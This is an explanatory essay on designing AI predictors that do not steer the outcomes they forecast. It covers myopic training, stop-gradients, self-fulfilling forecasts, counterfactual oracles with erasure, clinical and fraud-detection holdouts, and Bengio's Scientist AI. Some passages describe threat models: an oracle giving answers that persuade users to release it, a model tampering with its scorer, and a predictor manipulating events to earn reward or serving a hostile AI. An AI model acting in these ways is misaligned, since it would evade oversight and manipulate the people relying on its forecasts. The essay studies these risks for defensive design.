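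Ordinary text rewarded pre-caching much less. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on passages of 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the present token, but reading a frozen ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model's loss was 0.12 higher than the ordinary model's, which is small compared with the increase from removing access to earlier tokens. The myopic model did better at the start of a text but fell behind as the text grew longer. The third row gives a measurement that the Eiffel Tower example lacked. Preparing for later tokens seems to raise the ordinary model's loss on the present token by only about 0.02.

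Wu and colleagues further trained the Pythia models, a family of open language models, with both myopic and ordinary training at sizes up to 2.8 billion weights. The performance gap between the two grew with model size from 70 million weights upward. Conjecture's researchers had also found that the gap grew with scale. The Pythia models had already been through ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance a large model would lose if its training were myopic from the start. The largest models tested are also small by current standards.

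### What myopic training removes

In a later study, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that myopic training raised loss much more than Wu and colleagues had found. They trained very small models on simple children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it, so myopic training lowered the typical probability given to the correct token from about 8% to 4%. Their stop-gradient may have been stricter. Wu and colleagues let the loss at each token train the weights that read earlier states, while Rofin and colleagues describe placing the stop-gradient after those weights. The models and texts also differed, so the two results don't show how much myopia raises loss in general.

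The myopic models still learned grammar. Rofin and colleagues could read parts of speech and grammatical relations from these models' internal states about as well as from the ordinary models'. Myopic training probably impaired more complex processing that needs several attention layers to work together. In one of the artificial tasks, an early layer had to record which token came before each position for a later layer to use, and myopic models could not learn this task at all.

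Myopic training doesn't remove every feature that is useful only later. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned at positions where it helps immediately will also appear at positions where it doesn't, which Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing. Myopic training also doesn't prevent a model from anticipating later tokens. In Gemma 2, a Google language model, the features that mainly affected later predictions were less useful for guessing tokens several places ahead than the features that mainly affected the next prediction. Much of a model's foresight therefore seems to come from breadcrumbs, features that help with the next prediction and also happen to help with later ones, and stop-gradients leave these in place.

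*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) divided models into blocks of layers and stopped gradients between the blocks instead of between positions. With four blocks, the added loss fell slightly as models grew from 125 million to 400 million weights, from 0.132 to 0.112 in one design. The growing loss added by myopic training may therefore come from what larger models do across positions rather than from blocked gradients in general, but models with 400 million weights are too small to settle this.

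Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models may be safer or easier to interpret, because everything they compute serves the next prediction. But this prediction myopia is different from consequence-blindness. An ordinary model trained on fixed human text already has a consequence-blind objective, whether or not gradients flow between positions. And a model with these stop-gradients can still learn to steer if developers train it by reinforcement learning on its own answers. When an early word improves the rest of the answer, the reward reinforces that word directly, without passing back through attention.

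### Between a prediction and its results

To protect consequence-blindness, the stop-gradient has to go on the results of the prediction:

```
p    = model(question)
publish(p)
y    = stop_gradient(observed outcome)
loss = -log(probability that p gave to y)
```

The stop-gradient instruction is redundant if y comes from the real world or is the model's own text returned as ordinary training data, because training on collected data already leaves out the steering term.

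Developers need an explicit stop-gradient when the predictor's output feeds into something the code can differentiate, such as a simulated audience or a second network. In Oesterheld's toy model, for example, a stop-gradient on the first head's guess would prevent training from shaping that guess to help the second head.

The effect is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no forecast. Let f(p) be the true probability of the event once people have seen the forecast p. With f(p) held constant, the average gradient of the log score is

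(f(p) − p) / (p(1 − p))

This is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when it is too high, so training moves each forecast toward the probability that the forecast itself produced.

Suppose that a forecast of p gives the event a probability of f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast of 0.9 then gives a probability of 0.82, so training with the stop-gradient lowers the forecast until it reaches 0.5, where it is accurate. The expected loss there is 0.69. A predictor rewarded for its influence on the event would do better by staying at 0.9, where the forecast is wrong but the expected loss is 0.50. Here the stop-gradient both removes a real incentive to steer the event and makes the forecast accurate.

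### How retraining reaches a self-fulfilling forecast

Removing the incentive doesn't remove the influence. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank run much like the earlier example, in which a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast p and the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points, the forecasts that remain accurate after publication. Suppose developers repeatedly publish a forecast, observe how often runs occur in many similar cases and retrain the model to predict that frequency. Each new forecast is then f of the previous one. The table shows two predictors that start on either side of 0.6.

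| Rounds of retraining | Starting at 0.59 | Starting at 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A forecast of 0.59 slightly reassures depositors, which lowers the true probability of a run to 0.588. The next model learns this lower figure, and its forecast reassures them a little more. If the first forecast is 0.61, it slightly alarms depositors instead, and the probability rises with each new model. Both predictors end up accurate, but the chance of a run is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second.

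Training did not reward either predictor for moving depositors. Like the earlier forecasts of 5% and 95%, the two final forecasts have the same expected loss. A difference of 0.02 in the starting forecasts determined the bank's future, and that difference could come from the random initial weights or from a few unusual cases in the first dataset.

The forecast of 0.6 is also accurate, but retraining moves nearby forecasts away from it. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the forecast's error by the slope of f. The slope is 1.225 at 0.6, so a small error grows by about 22% a round. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so errors shrink there.

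In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson still prefer a predictor with a stop-gradient to one without. Its forecasts are honest, which makes them better guides to decisions, and it doesn't select among fixed points to serve a goal. But they warn that the process of finding a fixed point can itself lead to bad outcomes, and they consider it safer to predict things the predictor can't influence. A stop-gradient is therefore most useful where every fixed point is acceptable, which isn't true of the bank. Its developers could start with a low forecast to protect it, but they would then be choosing the outcome.

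### When retraining converges

Retraining leaves a performatively stable model unchanged. If D(θ) again stands for the data that deploying θ produces, a stable model θ* satisfies

θ* = argmin_θ Risk(θ, D(θ*))

The data on the right stay fixed while θ varies, as under a stop-gradient. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a single probability forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule (one where only the honest report gets the best expected score), the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

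Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, proved when retraining reaches such a model in an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their condition uses three quantities:

- ε limits how much the data can change when the model's weights change. The paper measures the change in the data by earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another.
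- β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change as the weights or data change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. It must be positive, which makes the loss strongly convex, like a bowl with no flat directions.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

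For one forecast scored by squared error, β and γ both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1, meaning that the outcome must move less than one for one with the forecast. The example with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p satisfies this condition and has one fixed point. The bank example does not satisfy it, because the slope of f rises to about 1.24 between the lowest and highest fixed points.

Retraining can fail to converge if any part of the condition is missing. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, an event is certain not to happen if the forecast is 0.5 or more and certain to happen if it is lower. A traffic warning that everyone obeys would behave this way. Under full retraining, the forecast then alternates between 0 and 1 forever and is wrong every time. Stopping the gradient through the drivers' reactions can't help, because no forecast is stable.

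When the condition holds and the loss doesn't change too sharply with the data, the paper also bounds the distance between a stable model and the performatively optimal one. The bound is proportional to ε, so a predictor with little influence has little to gain from steering. Where the loss lacks enough curvature, the paper suggests adding a penalty on large weights. Oesterheld and colleagues object that this penalty makes the scoring rule improper, so an honest forecast no longer gets the best score even when the predictor has no influence.

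These guarantees don't directly cover large language models, because a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights. Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by making the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its weights. This is more natural, since people react to a model's predictions, and two networks with different weights can make the same ones.

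Retraining on old data as well as new can also help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges to a stable model for a broader class of problems, and in their tests it was also faster. Language-model developers already do something similar when they keep old web pages in a new training set. However, using old data doesn't change which models are stable, so a forecast of 0.9 would still confirm itself in the bank example.

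### Rewards and selection that ignore stop-gradients

A stop-gradient works only if backpropagation would otherwise carry the incentive. Reinforcement learning can reward steering without differentiating through the results:

```
p      = sample a forecast from the model
reward = stop_gradient(score of p on the observed outcome)
loss   = -reward * log(probability of choosing p)
```

The code already treats the reward as a constant, but the reward is a measured score whose size depends on what the forecast did to the world. In the earlier example where f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, a model that chooses equally often between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 gets average scores of −0.69 and −0.50, respectively. The update therefore makes the model more likely to choose 0.9, whereas training on the outcomes themselves would have lowered that forecast to 0.5.

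Learning a table of scores has the same result. If a system tries forecasts at random and records the average score of each, every update moves an entry toward an observed score. But those scores include the effect of each forecast's own influence, so the forecast with the highest average is the performatively optimal one, as Oesterheld and colleagues note.

An outer loop compares models by their finished scores, which include the results of each model's influence, and doesn't use their gradients. If one model forecasts 0.5 and another 0.9 in the same example, selection by score keeps the second. Training with a stop-gradient will keep pulling each model's forecasts toward 0.5, but selection can work against this pull. For instance, a search over training settings could favour a high starting forecast and a learning rate so low that the forecast barely moves. Krueger and colleagues produced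 this kind of failure with population-based training.

Developers could partly extend stop-gradients to selection by scoring every candidate on the same outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a related comparison using regret, the amount by which a predictor's total score falls short of a benchmark. They score the benchmark forecasts on the outcomes that followed the predictor's own forecasts, rather than those the benchmark forecasts would have caused. Under some technical conditions, a predictor's average regret then goes to zero if and only if its average prediction error does. To achieve this, the predictor has to be accurate but doesn't have to find the outcome that is easiest to predict.

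A shared set of outcomes still favours whichever model produced them. If the newspaper has been publishing a forecast of 0.9, runs will occur in 90% of cases. A candidate that forecasts 0.1 will then look badly wrong, even though its forecast would also have come true if published.

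## Training only on cases where nobody saw the prediction

Stop-gradients leave a forecast's influence on the outcome in place. Another measure removes that influence from the training cases. Developers hide a small random share of predictions from everyone, publish the rest, and train only on the hidden cases once their outcomes are known.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that some answer would persuade its users to release it, which would give it the highest possible reward. A safe design has to ensure that the oracle gains nothing by giving that answer.

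The oracle gives an answer o about some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. A random draw determines whether an erasure event, E, occurs. Usually it does not. The oracle then receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. In an erasure event, nobody ever reads it. An automatic scorer stores the answer, waits for the true value of F and awards the score S(F, o). The reward is therefore

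R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for giving answer o is

P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]

The random draw fixes P(E), so the answer can affect only the other factor. Since nobody reads o in an erasure event, F has the same distribution there whatever o is. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty under exactly this condition, so the best answer is E(F | E), the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. If the score is the negative squared error, the other factor becomes

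−Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)²

The oracle can't gain by making F easier to predict, because its answer doesn't change the variance. It can only reduce the squared term, which is zero when the answer is honest. A message that persuades people to release the oracle earns no reward, because people read only the answers whose reward is already set to zero.

This argument, unlike the one for a stop-gradient, does not depend on how the system learns. Reinforcement learning on erased cases and choosing among models by their scores on those cases also favour the honest answer, as long as each answer has no effect beyond its own question.

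### The 26-company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i earns 26 − i. If people see it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network was trained only on cases where nobody saw the forecast. Its error fell to zero on those cases but not on published forecasts.

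Take the company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. The network learns to say 6, and publication raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Suppose a developer retrained on published outcomes instead. The next forecast would be 7.8, which would raise the profit to 8.88, and the forecast would keep rising until it satisfied

p = 4.2 + 0.6p

which gives p = 10.5. Retraining produces an accurate forecast of a profit that the forecasts themselves have inflated by 75%. Training on erased cases produces a forecast that is too low but stays at 6. Correcting it by hand is harder than it looks, since a developer who published 7.8 would see a profit of 8.88. Across all 26 companies, the average squared error on published forecasts stays at about 19 however long training continues.

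The experiment confirms the arithmetic more than it tests safety, because the network was far too simple to search for ways around the design and people's reactions followed a fixed formula.

### Versions for ordinary predictors

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) restates the design as ordinary supervised learning that continues while the system is in use. The design therefore needs neither a reward nor an agent that seeks one. In this version, an erasure event means that the case was randomly selected for training.

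Developers should wait until the model has answered before randomly choosing which answers to hide and use for training. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay by Paul Christiano, explains that if the model cannot predict which cases developers will pick, it cannot behave differently on them, so good behaviour in training must carry over to the published answers. A model that could recognise the hidden cases might answer those honestly and use its other answers to influence events. Christiano considers such strict precautions excessive for most present uses, and values them mainly as a check that some practical solution exists for very capable systems.

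Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adapts the design to a model that predicts the next item in a series. The model's history contains past observations and past predictions, with a special symbol e wherever a prediction was erased. The model always predicts the next observation as if e came next. If nothing leaks, the prediction makes no difference to what follows:

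P(y | h, e, p) = P(y | h, e, p′)

Here h is the history, y is the next observation, and p and p′ are any two predictions. Armstrong suggests also asking for a prediction without e and comparing the two to see how much influence the prediction could have. For the company above, the predictions would be 6 with e and 10.5 without it. But a model can learn to predict 10.5 only from cases where the prediction was published, and training on those cases restores the loop that erasure was meant to cut.

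### The cost in data

If developers erase 1% of predictions, they need a million questions to obtain 10,000 scored cases. The table shows how long that would take a service that answers 1,000 questions a day.

| Erasure rate | Questions needed for 10,000 scored cases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 million | 27 years |
| 1% | 1 million | 2.7 years |
| 10% | 100,000 | 100 days |

Users lose 10,000 answers in every row of the table. Withholding answers at a lower rate makes each user less likely to lose one, but the model learns more slowly and may become outdated as the world changes. Questions about next year also take a year to score.

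Medical statisticians have worked out how many cases to hide. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, consider a risk score that doctors use to choose treatments. Some patients, the holdout set, receive no score, and developers retrain the score on them alone. If N is the number of patients and n the number held out, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

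where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) the average cost for a patient whose score came from n held-out cases. A larger holdout improves the score for everyone else but leaves more patients without it.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best holdout size was 10,271, or about 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313 with almost the same expected number of cases (8,164 instead of 8,172), so the exact size matters little. They did not have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate the score's rate of improvement.

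If a score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best holdout size grows only with the square root of N. A service with 100 times as many users would then need to hide only ten times as many predictions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total loss from using a holdout can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). The loss grows at least in proportion to N if the score is never updated, or if it is retrained on patients it has already affected.

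### Answers about a world without the forecast

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that an answer which assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong world, because that assumption becomes false as soon as somebody does. The paper instead considers what will happen after people read the answer, and tries to deal with the problem that any of several answers may then come true.

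The objection is serious for an investor who reads a forecast of 6 and then sees a profit of 7.8, but much weaker for a doctor deciding whom to treat. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat more heavily when the score is higher, the score could settle at 30% after retraining on treated patients. That figure would be accurate, but it would lead to milder treatment than the patient's untreated risk calls for. A model trained on untreated patients would give a score of 50%, which is the risk the doctor needs to know.

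Warnings work the same way. If a traffic jam is certain unless drivers are warned, and they always heed the warning, an erasure-trained predictor will keep forecasting jams. Its published forecasts will always be wrong, but drivers will be better off for having heard them.

Erasure also stops the drift that stop-gradients allow. In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 30% when no forecast is published. An erasure-trained predictor keeps forecasting 30%, although publishing that figure lowers the chance to about 25%. The forecast is slightly too high, but it doesn't depend on where training started, unlike the forecast of a predictor retrained on outcomes that followed its published forecasts.

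### Substitute forecasts

Hiding a forecast achieves little if people can get the same information elsewhere. Hudson and Treutlein expect users to repeat or rephrase a question whose answer was hidden, because they still want to know. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid putting the question to a second oracle after an erasure. Suppose users break this rule after a fraction r of erasures and publish the forecast they obtain from a copy of the same model. In the company example, the model's forecast settles at

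p = (6 − 1.8r) / (1 − 0.6r)

| Share of erasures followed by a repeat question | Final forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 6.2 |
| 50% | 7.3 |
| 100% | 10.5 |

Occasional lapses do little harm here, but if users always ask again, erasure has no effect at all.

Rival companies create the same problem without anyone breaking a rule. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. When one company hides its forecast, the public still sees the other's. Each oracle learns to predict a world that is reacting to its rival's forecast, and the two can end up at the same fixed point as a single published forecast. If three companies each hid 1% of their forecasts independently, all three forecasts would be hidden on only one question in a million. To avoid this, the companies would have to agree to hide forecasts on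 the same questions.

Training a model to predict a world without oracles would avoid this, but nobody can produce such a world to train on. Hudson and Treutlein suggest a compromise in which the hypothetical world contains a simpler oracle with fixed answers. Developers could implement it by publishing the simple forecast whenever they hide the model's. If the simple forecast for the company were 5, its profit would be 7.2 in those cases, and the model would learn to predict 7.2. Publishing that prediction would produce a profit of 8.52, reducing the error from 1.8 to about 1.3. Users would also always receive some answer, but the model must not be able to influence the simple oracle's forecasts.

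### Influence that outlasts the question

Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof treats each question as a separate episode, but published forecasts can change the conditions under which later questions arise. In Krueger and colleagues' supervised test, for example, predicting just above 0.5 raises the loss by 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by σ² in the next. Suppose that developers erase the prediction in 1% of rounds before anyone sees it, and score only those rounds. If a learner steers by always predicting just above 0.5, its loss still rises by 0.25 in each scored round. But the previous round's prediction was public 99% of the time, so its loss also falls by 0.99σ² on average. Erasure therefore barely reduces the incentive to steer, since steering now improves the score when σ² exceeds 0.253 instead of 0.25.

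Gradient updates on the scored rounds would still not reward that saving, but an outer loop could. In a comment on Dai's post, a researcher writing as Ofer gives an extreme example, an algorithm that randomises a model's weights after every failure and leaves them unchanged after every success. Each update depends only on the current episode, yet the models that last longest are those whose behaviour makes later episodes succeed.

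People can also carry a model's influence into cases where nobody saw its prediction. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that doctors may learn how a score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients without a score. They are not very concerned, because the next update can track a lasting change in practice like any other trend. It is a larger problem for consequence-blindness, because these patients' outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the model.

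### Scoring answers that nobody reads

The proof also assumes that the model can't tamper with the scorer. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, replying to Dai, argued that this assumes too much, because the scorer is a physical machine and protecting it from a very capable system is as hard as confining that system. Christiano answered that gradient descent would not train a model to hack the scorer, so the danger is a model that acquires that goal for some other reason. Dai at first agreed, then pointed out that even a model that cares only about the true distance between its answer and the outcome could reduce that distance by changing the outcome. Training on erased cases would not reveal this goal unless the model found a way to act on it.

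The scorer also limits which questions developers can ask. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, somebody must test it in the cases where the answer stays hidden, or there will be no outcome to score. A mistake in recording the outcomes will affect every answer that people later read, and people can't catch it by inspecting the hidden answers.

### Randomised holdouts in practice

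Stripe, an online payments company, has used a form of erasure to train its fraud detector. Manapat, who was then managing a team at Stripe, says in the talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* that when the company retrained its model a year after the first version, the new model was much worse. The old model had been blocking suspicious payments, so nobody could see whether those payments were fraudulent.

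Stripe's remedy was to let through a random share of the payments that the model would have blocked. If the share is 5%, each payment let through represents 20 similar ones, so it receives 20 times the normal weight in training. In Manapat's illustration, the model would block 100,000 of a million payments. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds are among the payments that the model approved, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

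Manapat recommends letting through more payments near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and very few of those it scores as almost certainly fraudulent. This lowers the cost of fraud but makes the estimates noisier, because a payment that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through must be counted as 1,000 payments. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

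Stripe can treat its scores for payments it always approves as unread predictions at no extra cost, because a score changes nothing unless it triggers a block. Hospitals can't do the same with patients who received a score but no treatment, because the score may be why doctors didn't treat them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on people whom a model accepted can also undermine the guarantee that repeated retraining will settle on a stable model.

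Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) say in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that holdouts are not yet standard in medicine. Choosing patients at random gives the most representative group, but it means withholding a useful score from people without their consent. Choosing whole hospitals at random is simpler for doctors, but patients' care then depends on where they live, and the chosen hospitals may differ from the rest. Volunteers have consented but probably differ from other patients. If going without the score could seriously harm someone, Chislett and colleagues doubt that even consent would justify it. The held-out cases may therefore exclude the most urgent decisions, where a forecast often has the greatest influence.

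### Asking a model to assume that nobody reads its answer

Developers might avoid the drawbacks of erasure by asking a trained model to predict a world in which its answer stays unread. Hubinger and colleagues warn that because people seldom ignore a powerful predictor, the model may infer from the unread answer that a deceptive AI has taken control. Its prediction would then describe what happens under that AI, and might include text that the AI would write.

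One proposal is to give the model an innocent explanation for why nobody saw its answer. Users commit in advance to ignoring the answer if a random number generator produces a certain value, then ask the model to assume that it did. This works less well the rarer the value is. If the model believes there is a one in 10,000 chance that a hostile AI controls the generator and would make the users ignore the answer, then a value rarer than that makes the hostile AI the more likely explanation.

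| Chance that the generator tells users to ignore the answer | Probability of a hostile AI, given that they ignore it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

A high erasure rate therefore makes the hypothetical safer and speeds up training. But Hubinger and colleagues remain generally pessimistic, mainly because other predictors in the imagined world could still anticipate the hidden answer and act on it. They are more hopeful about asking about worlds with no powerful AI.

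*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also proposes asking the system for probabilities on the assumption that it deletes its output immediately. The paper warns that if this assumption contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined, so any answer is as valid as any other. As a precaution, a second copy of the system would assess whether showing people the answer could cause harm.

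Real erasure has an advantage over both proposals, because developers can check the answers against outcomes that actually occurred. But it doesn't entirely prevent a model from reasoning about who controls those outcomes. Dai worries that an oracle might predict that a hostile government or AI will one day take over its training signal, and give answers that serve that government or AI.

### Erasure for web text

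Erasure is hard to define for a language model trained on the web. When the model predicts the next word of a web page, the page's author has never seen that prediction, so in a narrow sense it is already unread. But the author may have been influenced by the model's earlier answers, and developers can't withhold those from a random 1% of authors.

Training only on text that people wrote is a partial substitute. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained this way would learn that its data never include AI output, and would then predict only human writing, even for a future full of AIs. But the filter must be almost perfect for the model to learn this rule, because every AI-written document that gets through contradicts it. A hostile AI could also get around the filter by persuading people to write what it wants.

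Developers could instead withhold predictions by topic. A company might pick 1% of forecasting questions at random, have its chatbot decline to answer them for a year, and then train the chatbot on news about them. The chatbot would give no direct answers to those questions during that year, but users could still ask a rival or ask about something closely related.

Writing assistants are a more promising place to start. An assistant could hide its suggestion a random 1% of the time and train only on what the person then types. The outcome is available within seconds, and the user loses very little. The text would still reflect any habits the person had picked up from earlier suggestions.

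## Training on a fixed dataset with deployed outputs treated as interventions

A predictor trained on erased cases forecasts what happens when nobody reads its answer. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a design, the Scientist AI Predictor, that should also forecast what happens when people do read its answer. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio leads, is developing it. The model learns to answer questions about the effects of releasing its answers, but because each training run uses a frozen dataset, the effects of real releases never change the model during that run.

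### Recording text as claims

The Predictor takes a statement y and some context x, and returns Q(y | x), its probability that y is true given x. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05. An ordinary language model would instead give probabilities for the next word.

Much of the available text is false or disputed, so developers first convert every source into one of two kinds of record. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of an executed program, or a proved result. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a particular time and place. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset records that the company said so, and the Predictor has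 to estimate whether the product is safe.

Training rewards the Predictor for explaining these records. For every claim, it must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation, and a second component, the Explainer, proposes others. The Predictor therefore practices judging truth even in subjects such as politics, where nearly all the data are claims. The factual records are still necessary because they establish the format in which people will later ask about facts.

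If the Predictor's own answers return as web pages, the dataset should label them as things the Predictor said. A thousand copies of a mistaken forecast would then be evidence of how far it had spread, not that it was right. But labelling does not remove the forecast's influence on events. If investors sell because of a forecast, the price actually falls, so a correctly labelled measurement of the price still includes the forecast's effect. And if someone posts the Predictor's answer under their own name, it will look like an independent opinion unless a log or signed origin record shows that it came from the Predictor.

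Bengio and colleagues specify what the labels must distinguish but give no algorithm for assigning them. They recommend treating a source as a claim when in doubt, and expect occasional errors. In an interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors would probably make little difference.

A forum post about an earlier version of the proposal, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that training on human text still produces a model that can play malicious characters. Labelling is meant to prevent this by teaching the Predictor that a person wrote a threat, rather than teaching it to continue the threat. However, Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary next-word predictions could in principle be recovered from the Predictor. It would therefore still be able to imitate people, even if it did not use this ability to answer questions about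 facts.

### The Bayesian posterior as the target

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement after updating prior beliefs on all the evidence:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

P_0 is a prior over possible causal models of the world that favours those with shorter descriptions, and D_n is the dataset of n records. Suppose two models are equally likely beforehand and the data are four times as probable under the first as under the second. Their posterior probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2. If the first model gives rain a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.6, the posterior probability of rain is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20.

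The prior and the data completely determine the posterior probability of each statement, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for so many statements, so developers train a neural network to approximate it. The training objective J must be zero when the network matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise.

In addition, no objective, update or choice of checkpoint may reward or penalise a Predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers, whether those consequences are observed, predicted or desired. This rules out reinforcement learning on measured scores and selection by accuracy after deployment, neither of which a stop-gradient prevents. Developers may choose checkpoints only by measures calculated from D_n. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes the resulting training signal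 as myopic, because it concerns only the accuracy of the current answer given the data at hand.

Stop-gradients can still help to enforce the ban. Bengio and colleagues suggest an objective with two parts:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The first part of the objective fits the Predictor's beliefs about the past, including the causes of what is recorded in the data. The second makes its forecasts agree with those beliefs. The stop-gradient, sg, prevents the second part from changing beliefs about the past to suit a forecast. Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out whether this objective meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

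### Released predictions as interventions

The design relies on a distinction between observing a forecast and setting one. If a well-informed newspaper publishes a high forecast of a bank run, that is evidence that the bank was already in trouble. An intervention, written do(…), sets the forecast from outside. It provides no evidence about the bank's past finances and changes only what happens next, such as how depositors react. The Predictor must be able to answer questions like

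Q(run | x, do(released forecast = 0.9))

LawZero's earlier proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, was to ask the system for probabilities on the assumption that it deletes its answer. Probabilities that assume the answer is released are more useful to someone who will act on the forecast.

To teach the Predictor about interventions, Bengio and colleagues suggest training it on questions generated from causal diagrams. They also suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues call answering hypothetical questions about interventions accurately an open problem. Before its first deployment, the Predictor has no data on how people react to its own forecasts, so it has to generalise from their reactions to other forecasters. But depositors might react very differently to an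 AI with a reputation for being right.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects more broadly that passively collected data cannot identify the correct causal model without causal assumptions or actions. A commenter replied that good assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually come before their effects and that people mostly use causal language correctly. Another reply was that such a system would only index what people already know about causes.

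The design assumes that causes cannot come after their effects and that the mechanisms that governed past events also govern future ones. The dataset can also include experiments by other people or AI agents. The objection is therefore weaker for a drug tested in trials than for the influence of the Predictor's own forecasts.

### Choosing which forecast to release

A forecast q is consistent if the Predictor would still give it after taking account of its release:

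q = Q(y | x, do(released prediction = q))

The table shows the Predictor's answers for five possible forecasts in the bank example used for stop-gradients, assuming it has correctly learned how depositors respond.

| Forecast released | Expected probability of a run |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all consistent. Repeated retraining would reach only 0.1 or 0.9, and only after developers had published many forecasts. With this method, they can find all three before publishing any.

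The scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, chooses among these forecasts instead of the Predictor. It must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. These may include the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so the scaffold could release 0.1 to protect the bank. Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested ignoring consequences here too, for instance by choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the least certain forecast, the scaffold would release 0.6, and a bank run would follow 60% of the time.

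Hudson and Treutlein warned that choosing the forecast that is better for humanity requires someone to define "better", a problem oracles were supposed to avoid. Putting the choice in the scaffold makes the definition visible, but it could still be wrong. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours the example of an election in which people vote for whichever candidate the AI names. Any rule for choosing which candidate's victory to forecast would decide the election, so the scaffold should probably withhold both forecasts.

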